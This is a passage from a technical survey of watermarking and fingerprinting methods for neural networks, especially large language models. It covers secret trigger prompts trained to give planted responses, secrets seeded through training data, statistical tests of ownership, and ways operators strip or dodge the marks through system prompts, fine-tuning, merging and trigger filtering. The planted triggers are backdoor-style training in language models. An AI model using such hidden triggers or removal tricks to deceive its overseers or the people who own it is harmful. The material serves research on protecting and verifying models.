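Yadollahi, Shoeleh and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Black-box Watermarking for Deep Neural Network using Inverse Document Frequency*, change the text as well as the label. They worked with IMDB film reviews, which are positive or negative, and with e-mails that are either spam or not. Their method ranks the words of each document by TF-IDF, a common measure of how characteristic a word is. For a word w in document D it is

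tf(w, D) × log(N/df(w)),

where tf is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents and df is the number of documents that contain the word. A word that appears almost everywhere scores close to zero.

To make a pair of triggers, the owner does the following:

1. Pick a document from each class and remove very common words such as "the".
2. Find the K words with the lowest scores in each document.
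3. Exchange these words between the two documents.
4. Exchange the labels too, and replace the originals in the training data with the altered versions.

A positive review thus keeps its most characteristic words, receives some bland ones from a negative review, and gets the label "negative". The researchers used K = 80, with 200 triggers for the reviews and 100 for the e-mails. This K is puzzling for the e-mails, whose length the paper lists as 19. If two documents exchanged all their words as well as their labels, both labels would be correct.

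| Data | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Recovery rate, unmarked | Recovery rate, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.5% | 92.02% | 10.5% | 98.0% |
| E-mails | 98.3% | 97.5% | 12.8% | 88.3% |

When the researchers exchanged the highest-scoring words instead, the marked models returned only about 54% of the planted labels. They also pruned the review model and report that its loss and accuracy changed little. They conclude that the watermark is robust, but these figures measure how well the model performs its task, not the recovery rate after pruning.

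With two classes, a match rate of 1/C would be 50%, but the unmarked models matched only 10.5% and 12.8% because the owner always plants the wrong label. The test that He and colleagues designed is two-sided, so it flags too few matches as well as too many. The unmarked review model matched 21 of 200 labels, which gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³² at an assumed rate of 1/2, so the test would make an honest developer look guilty.

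Counting only the triggers that the suspect model gets wrong does not help here. Each review has only one wrong label, so every mistake matches the planted label, and the chance rate of 1/(C − 1) is 1. The planted labels are not random, so they cannot be used to calculate a p-value. A model that returns 98% of them is still highly suspicious, since few useful classifiers would misclassify so many reviews, but that conclusion rests on a judgement about how accurate an unmarked model would be.

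An owner can restore the calculation by tossing a coin for each document to decide whether to plant the wrong label or keep the true one. Any unconnected model then matches each label with a probability of exactly 1/2, however accurate it is. A recovery rate of 98% on 200 such triggers would have a p-value of about 2⁻¹⁷⁴. The true labels count as evidence only because the owner chose them by the same coin toss, so the verifier has to accept a set in which about half the labels are correct, which the rules of the 2018 scheme don't allow.

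### One-word answers from a translation model

In *Yes We can*, Lounici, Njeh and colleagues watermarked an English–French translation model that is a Transformer rather than a recurrent network. A Transformer relates all the words of a sentence to one another instead of working through them in order. In 2021, He and colleagues wrote that this design dominated text generation, so the experiment is closer to current translation systems than Tan and colleagues' experiment with a GRU.

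The triggers ask for a single random word in place of a translation. There are three kinds of input:

- **Noise:** a random string of letters, such as "JkfpknfbdOkPfs".
- **Foreign words:** Spanish or Turkish words, which an English–French model should not normally receive.
- **Reordered sentences:** an English sentence with its words out of order, such as "San to yesterday I Francisco went".

The researchers trained a finished model on just ten triggers for 100 epochs. They switched off dropout, which normally discourages memorising, because they wanted the model to memorise. They also applied the three kinds of trigger to other tasks, including predicting how much money a customer will spend, spotting malaria parasites in images of blood cells, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. For the malaria classifier, noise and photographs of dogs replaced random strings and foreign words, and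 the third kind was a blood-cell image with a small added pattern.

The table gives the range over the three kinds of trigger. For customer spending, the score is the root mean square error, so lower is better.

| Task | Ordinary inputs, unmarked | Ordinary inputs, marked | Triggers, unmarked | Triggers, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 40.5 | 38.8–38.9 | 0.01–0.08 | 100 |
| Customer spending (error) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 11.0–14.7 | 0.09–0.87 |
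| Malaria (accuracy) | 94.58% | 93.33–94.0% | 52–60% | 99.75–100% |
| Pole balancing (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 0–50% | 82–98% |

Translation quality fell by about 1.6 BLEU with only ten triggers, three times the drop estimated for the trigger set in Tan and colleagues' model. The models and data differ, but one likely reason for the larger drop is that this model's additional training used only triggers, with no ordinary sentences to help preserve translation quality.

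Each answer is one word from a vocabulary of 58,101 entries, so Lounici and colleagues set the chance of a match at 1/58,101. This is correct if the owner draws the words uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Ten matches out of ten then have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

The acceptance threshold, however, is too low for the researchers' target of one false alarm in a million. They accept a claim at a BLEU score of 10 out of 100, which they treat as one correct word in ten, but an unconnected model would get at least one of the ten words right about once in 5,800 tries. Requiring two correct words would reduce this to about once in 75 million. Counting correct words directly would also be better, since a BLEU score is not a share of correct answers.

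Predicted spending raises a different problem because the output is a number. Lounici and colleagues accept a claim if the average error on the triggers is below 0.96. They get this threshold by dividing the range of planted values, 1 to 25, into 25 parts. As they point out, the threshold does not depend on the number of triggers, so a larger set gives no more confidence. Counting how many predictions fall in the right part would solve this. If the owner chose the parts uniformly at random, each prediction would have a 1/25 chance of matching, and the binomial formula would apply again.

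The translation triggers differ in how easily an operator can filter them. A simple detector of random letters stopped the noise triggers without affecting normal translations. Translating each query into Italian and back took three times as long and did not stop the foreign words or the reordered sentences. Sending each query to ten translation models and discarding the most unusual answers stopped all three kinds of trigger, but the operator would need nine other good models and ten times the computation.

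Storing the weights at lower precision did not harm the translation model's watermark. Lounici and colleagues did not try fine-tuning the model, which would have been a more demanding test. In image classifiers, fine-tuning most easily removed watermarks that had been added after training.

### Harmless phrases instead of wrong translations

Xiang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Your NLG Models with Semantic and Robust Watermarks*, object to planting wrong translations, arguing that such outputs could harm users and that an operator can detect the unusual inputs. Their triggers are ordinary phrases that follow a grammatical pattern, such as "an important issue". The owner looks up the model's second most likely translation of the noun and trains the model to prefer it whenever the noun follows those particular words. The training data include many sentences with the phrase and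 others that teach the model to translate the noun as usual elsewhere. To test a suspect model, the owner submits sentences containing the phrases and counts how often the preferred translation appears.

A customer would hardly notice this watermark, but each match is weaker evidence. The second most likely translation is usually reasonable, so an independently trained model may choose it too, and nobody can calculate how often. The owner could fix this by borrowing the idea behind the synonym watermark and using a secret hash to choose between the first and second translation of each phrase. An independently trained model would then match at most half of the phrases on average. Each match would provide only one bit of evidence, compared with almost 16 bits for a random word from a vocabulary of 58,101, so the owner would need many more phrases.

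*VertMark* (2026), a method for language models in specialist fields, also uses replacement words with a clear meaning. It computes the trigger words from the owner's identity and a secret, so the owner can reproduce the list. A false claimant would find it hard to forge one.

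## Large language models: from secret labels to secret responses

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It has no short list of classes from which an owner could draw a wrong label, but the owner can still plant a trigger set. Each trigger is a secret prompt, and the planted label is a response of one or more tokens.

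Papers on language models usually call such a prompt-response pair a fingerprint. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the owner sends the prompt x to the suspect model and checks whether the output begins with the response y. To plant the pairs, the owner fine-tunes the model on them with the same loss as in the 2018 method.

Earlier language models were often sold to customers who built their own classifiers on them, which made them harder to watermark. Li, Cheng and colleagues point out in *PLMmark* (2023) that the seller cannot assign a wrong class to a trigger without knowing the customer's classes. Their method derives trigger words from the owner's digital signature and trains the model to produce an unusual representation of any sentence containing one, so that the customer's classifier is likely to give an unexpected answer. A model that generates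 text does not need this workaround, because its owner can train it to give a chosen response to a trigger.

A language model's operator has more ways to change its output. Most services choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers, and a setting called the temperature controls how much they vary. The operator can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every user's message.

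### The chance of matching a response

Suppose the owner draws each of a response's n tokens independently and uniformly from k options. As with the random French sentences, a model unconnected to the owner's matches the whole response with probability at most k⁻ⁿ. If the owner draws a new response for each prompt, k⁻ⁿ replaces 1/C in the binomial formula.

Say the company in the running case also publishes a language model. It writes ten prompts and gives each a response of two words drawn from a list of 1,000, so a question about tides might get "copper Tuesday". Treating each word as one token, the chance match rate is 1,000⁻², or one in a million. A rival's chatbot then returns the planted words for four of the ten prompts. The probability of four or more accidental matches is about

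(10 choose 4) × (10⁻⁶)⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²,

or 2⁻⁷². Four matches here are nearly as strong as the 33 out of 40 pictures that gave the company 86 bits against the web service.

The calculation fails if the secret response is a natural answer to its prompt. Almost any chatbot will mention the Moon when asked about tides. Less obvious but sensible answers are still easier to match by accident than random words, and nobody can calculate the rate of accidental matches in advance. The owner therefore has to estimate it by trying the prompts on unrelated models. If ten such models each answered ten prompts without a match, the rate would probably be below about 3%, but the suspect model could still differ from all ten.

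Submitting the same prompt repeatedly also weakens the evidence. If the company submits each prompt 100 times and counts it as matched when any response fits, the chance of an accidental match rises to as much as one in 10,000 per prompt, and the probability of four such matches is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Four matches are still decisive, but only because the responses were hard to guess.

### One response for ten prompts

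*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) gives all ten secret prompts the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The prompts are scrambled mixtures of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The training set also includes fifty ordinary instructions, which help keep the model from producing nonsense. Marking a 13-billion-weight model took less than a minute on one graphics card.

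The design resembles IBM's single-label watermark more than it does shuffled labels. Even if the owner had drawn the word at random, there would have been only one draw, so ten matches would be no less probable than one. An English-speaking chatbot is unlikely to answer gibberish with "hedgehog" in Japanese, but the owner has to test other models to show this.

The paper marked 11 models and then fine-tuned them for three epochs on sets of about 15,000 to 73,000 examples. In the version that outsiders can check, ten models kept only 32% to 44% of the planted responses, and the eleventh kept 78%. A version with an extra adapter kept all the planted responses, but checking it requires some of the suspect model's weights.

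Recovery improved greatly when the owner placed the secret inside a short dialogue and trained the model only on the response. After fine-tuning, the recovery rate was 100% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data, and 75% in the other. At a temperature of 0.7, the average rate was between 87.5% and 100%. The dialogue format also did less harm to ordinary performance, which had dropped severely when the whole model was trained on the simpler prompts.

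Some models also learned the response too broadly. One produced it for 35.7% of prompts that resembled the secret ones, which would make the mark easier to find by probing. Gibberish prompts are also easy to filter out. *FPEdit* (2025) measured perplexity, a score of how surprising a text is to a language model, and found that these prompts scored far higher than ordinary instructions.

### A hash-chosen response for each question

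The closest counterpart to a shuffled-label trigger set is a Microsoft technique described in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024). It uses ten questions and a list of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". To choose the response to each question, it hashes that question together with the full lists of questions and responses. *EverTracer* (2025) describes the outcome as a random answer for each natural question. The questions can also be strings of random tokens, the textual equivalent of abstract images.

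The owner claims a model if it gives at least two of the ten responses. Unmarked models in the study matched less than once in 1,000 tries, and Russinovich and colleagues use this to calculate a false-alarm rate of about one in 22,000. They add that 1/256 is not a strict bound on the chance of a match. But if the hash acts like a uniform draw, and no response on the list is the beginning of another, an unconnected model's chance of a match is at most 1/256 on average. This gives a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 1,500 without any measurements. Requiring four matches would lower this limit to about one in 20 million, and requiring all ten would lower it to 2⁻⁸⁰.

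The low threshold also makes forgery easy. Russinovich and colleagues argue that nobody can forge a claim without fine-tuning the model, because guessing all ten responses succeeds with probability 256⁻¹⁰. But a false claimant needs only two matches, and can find them by the same trial and error as with hash-derived image labels. They could put the opening words of another model's ten answers on the list of 256, then keep changing an unused entry until two of the assigned responses match. About one attempt in 1,500 succeeds, so a computer needs well under a second. Russinovich and colleagues settle rival claims by testing the earliest public version of the model, but a list forged from that version would also pass this test. The owner therefore still needs a dated commitment or a much higher threshold.

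Marking the models did little harm to their scores on most benchmarks. The largest relative drop was 6.2%, on school mathematics problems, for a Llama model with eight billion parameters that was marked using natural questions.

### Thousands of pairs

An owner who has to reveal some pairs in every dispute will soon run out if there are only ten. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted up to 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. Each pair consisted of an ordinary English prompt of 16 tokens and a single-token response.

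The first attempt used responses drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. In an example with longer responses, a sentence about proteins is paired with one about Le Corbusier's architecture, much as a picture of a ship might be labeled "frog". The model's performance fell noticeably beyond 256 prompt-response pairs. As with abstract pictures, prompts made of random tokens did almost no damage to performance and survived fine-tuning better, but an operator can filter them out.

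The remedy is to choose responses that are unusual but still sensible. For each prompt, the method does the following:

1. Sort all tokens by the probability that the unmarked model gives them.
2. Set aside the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 0.8.
3. Draw one of the next three at random and plant it as the response.

The unmarked model gave these responses an average probability of 1.4%. Planting them takes smaller changes to the weights than planting random tokens. The table shows results for 1,024 pairs. The benchmark score is an average over six tests, and the recovery rate was measured after two epochs of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. The protective training keeps the weights close to their original values and mixes in text from the unmarked model.

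| Response | Protective training | Benchmark score | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unusual but sensible token | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The idea is similar to MAT's use of ambiguous pictures, and it also makes each match weaker evidence. Unlike MAT, it still draws the token at random. When the draw is from three equally likely tokens, an unconnected model can match the result at most a third of the time on average, so each match gives about 1.6 bits of evidence. A match on a token drawn from Llama's full vocabulary of about 128,000 would give 17 bits.

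Using many responses makes up for this. If 77% of 1,024 responses survive, the owner gets about 788 matches, compared with an average of 341 by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, which Nasery and colleagues also use, puts the probability of getting that many by chance at no more than about 10⁻¹⁶⁹. With only ten responses, the probability of matching all ten by chance would be about one in 59,000.

An owner can also test a model with one batch of pairs at a time. When 8,192 pairs were planted in a model, more than 60% survived fine-tuning. A batch of 100 would then typically give at least 60 matches, which an unconnected model would reach less than once in two million tries. The 8,192 pairs are enough for about 80 separate tests, even if every batch becomes public after use.

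The researchers also planted so many pairs to guard against collusion. If an owner gives each customer a copy with its own pairs, several customers can compare their copies' answers and suppress any that differ. To counter this, the owner assigns each pair at random to some of the copies, so that colluding customers still share a few. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the owner almost always identified a colluder once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy. Chain & Hash proposes that every two copies share at least two pairs, which would take about 4.2 million pairs for the same number of copies.

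### A key that scrambles the output

Masrani, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers*, designed a watermark to work for any sequence-to-sequence task, which turns one text into another, such as translation, summarising or writing code. They insert extra layers into a finished model and train them to pass ordinary inputs through unchanged. If the prompt contains a secret string of characters, the layers push the model towards giving every token the same probability, so it produces disconnected fragments of text rather than a particular planted response.

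The owner measures this with entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If H(c) is the average entropy over the tokens written in answer to prompt c, and c′ is the same prompt with the key inserted, the mark counts as present when

H(c′) − H(c) ≥ γ

for a chosen threshold γ. The owner can estimate the entropy from repeated answers if the service does not reveal probabilities.

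On Llama2-7B, the key worked on every prompt, and wrong keys triggered the test in 0.2% to 1.5% of cases. The score on a question-answering benchmark fell from 58.3% to between 43.0% and 48.3%, though Masrani and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal for most tasks.

They also removed the extra layers from a marked GPT-2, a much smaller model, and fine-tuned what was left. When only one layer had been added, the real key still passed 87.6% of the time after removal, but wrong keys now passed 86.3% of the time, so the test was useless. The model predicted the last word of a passage about as accurately as before, but it could no longer answer yes-or-no questions in the expected form. Models that had three or five added layers kept a readable mark after removal and lost more of their ability.

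This method keeps the secret trigger but uses no random label, so the binomial formula does not apply. An owner who drew the key at random could instead compare its effect with that of decoy keys drawn in the same way. If the real key raises the entropy more than each of 999 decoys does, the p-value is one in 1,000 under the null hypothesis that the tested model is unconnected to the owner's.

The table compares the designs with a shuffled-label trigger set.

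| Design | What the owner plants | Chance match rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled-label images, C classes | A randomly drawn class for each picture | 1/C |
| *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* | One word shared by ten prompts | Unknown |
| Russinovich and colleagues | One of 256 responses for each of ten questions | At most 1/256 |
| Nasery and colleagues | One of three unusual tokens for each of up to 24,576 prompts | At most 1/3 |
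| Masrani and colleagues | A key that scrambles any output | Unknown |

### Changed system prompts

An operator can disrupt a planted response without changing the weights. A system prompt that makes every answer begin with "ANSWER:" defeats a test that checks the first words of the response. Russinovich and colleagues tried seven such prompts, including one that made the model talk like a pirate and one that restricted it to discussing the weather. The pirate and weather prompts made the researchers' own mark unreadable in every model that had not been specially prepared.

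They then planted the pairs again under many different system prompts, so that the model learned to ignore the instructions when given a secret question. Random-token questions now kept more than 99% of their strength, which is the probability the model gives to the planted response, and natural questions kept 82.8% on average. But this remedy could help an operator find the triggers. The operator can tell the model to start every answer with a harmless prefix and block any answer that lacks it. A marked model will omit the prefix mainly when answering the owner's questions.

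The same study tested two other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The strength of Instructional Fingerprinting fell below 0.04 when the system prompt only asked for courteous answers. The recovery rate for the method of Nasery and colleagues fell from 100% to below 10% under prompts such as the pirate one. An option in its software raised the rate to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably in ordinary use.

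### Fine-tuning and merging

Studies disagree about how well these marks survive fine-tuning. Russinovich and colleagues report how many trials, apparently passes through all ten questions, an owner needs for a 99% chance of two different matches. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned for three epochs on medical conversations, the owner needed at most two trials with natural questions and 25 with random ones. After the base model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the owner needed up to 270 with natural questions.

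If two matches are enough to claim ownership, a claim that took 270 passes through the questions is weak evidence. An unmarked model has about a 72% chance of producing two different matches in that many passes, assuming, as the researchers do, that it matches each question once in 1,000 tries. The owner therefore has to fix the number of passes in advance.

*KinGuard* (2026) reports a worse result, in which two epochs of fine-tuning erased Chain & Hash entirely and left Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable. Part of the difference may come from how each study plants the marks. *EverTracer*, for example, uses LoRA to plant the marks for every method it compares. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* found that marks planted this way are easier to erase. Newer designs may do better. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*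 (2026), most models kept their planted responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca or medical conversations.

*CTCC* (2025) found that both Chain & Hash and Instructional Fingerprinting remained stable when the weights were stored at lower precision, at eight and four bits per weight.

Merging is more destructive. It combines the weights of two related models, in the simplest case as

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂,

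where θ₁ holds the marked weights and α is their share. The result can have abilities from both parents, so an operator may have good reasons to do it. When *KinGuard* merged a marked LLaMA2-7B with a model specialised in mathematics, both older marks disappeared quickly. On another model, Mistral, *ForgetMark* (2026) also found that Chain & Hash faded fast as the other model's share grew, while Instructional Fingerprinting partly survived.

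*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports that prompts with optimised prefixes achieved an AUC of 1 at every mixing ratio tested. But it merged Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-1.7B, a further-trained version of the same base model. Both parents therefore came from the model the owner was trying to recognise, which makes the test easier than a merger with an unrelated model.

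### Comparing probabilities instead of words

By late 2026, some researchers had moved away from matching text. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* found that existing black-box tests became less reliable as the temperature rose. The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, because each random choice affects everything after it.

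In the paper's own method, the owner collects ordinary answers from the suspect model and calculates how probable each token is under the owner's model and under several public ones, without having planted anything in the model beforehand. A small trained network then classifies the pattern as closer to the owner's model or not. The suspects in the experiments included fine-tuned, merged and compressed models, and models with different system prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the method detected 89% to 93% of the models derived from three reasoning models, and 54% to 100% of those derived from three ordinary ones.

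This is useful for finding suspects, but a false-alarm rate of 3% is far too high for an accusation, and that rate was measured on a particular collection of models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses a larger collection, LeafBench, which has 149 models from seven families and covers 13 kinds of later modification. Testing on any collection still can't provide the guarantee that a random draw does.

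### Secrets planted through training data

Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, plant secrets in a data set so that its owner can detect language models trained on it. They choose a prompt of 256 random tokens and a short random response as the secret, neither of which appears in the data. Instead, they write 64 passages that change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would, and scatter copies through the data set. These passages make up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

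To test the model, the owner supplies the prompt and the secret tokens so far, then checks whether the next secret token is among the model's ℓ most likely choices, so the model does not have to write the response itself. The calculation is the same as for checking whether a planted label is among a classifier's top five, with a chance rate of ℓ/V, where V is the vocabulary size.

With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a secret token would be among the model's top 20 choices by chance about once in 2,457 tries. Four five-token responses contain 20 secret tokens, and the probability that ten of them would be in the top 20 by chance is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Bouaziz and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for a model with 1.4 billion weights. Smaller models learned the secrets less well. In a test with five-token responses, the top 20 included 100% of the secret tokens for the 1.4-billion-weight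 model, 80% for one with 360 million weights and 20% for one with 135 million. Benchmark scores did not change noticeably.

As with *Data Taggants*, a match is evidence about training data and does not prove that anyone copied a model. The researchers also put the crafted passages into a different data set of the same kind, and models trained on it matched just as often. The test therefore detects exposure to the passages, regardless of which data set contained them. Further training on clean data left the result unchanged, so the test also detects models fine-tuned from an exposed one.

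An owner who publishes both a data set and a model could plant one set of secret prompt-response pairs in the data set and a second, private set in the model during its last stage of training. A suspect model that returns only the data set's responses was probably trained on the data. If it also returns the responses from the private set, it is more likely to be a copy of the owner's model, provided that the private pairs have not leaked.

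### When the output is a movement

A planted wrong answer could be dangerous in a robot. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movement commands, such as seven numbers that specify how to shift, turn and close a robot's gripper.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mark out of normal operation. The method hides a faint pattern in the training images and leaves the correct movements unchanged. To check a suspect model, the verifier replaces two of the model's components with specially trained ones, which output a probability that the model carries the mark. This probability was above 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones, and it stayed near 100% for marked models after fine-tuning on other tasks. Marking changed the robot's task success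 rate by a few percentage points in either direction.

The verifier needs access to the suspect model's internal components, which a remote service would not normally offer. The probability also comes from a trained detector and is not based on a random label. As with a restored output layer, the verifier should accept only components that the owner committed to before releasing the model.
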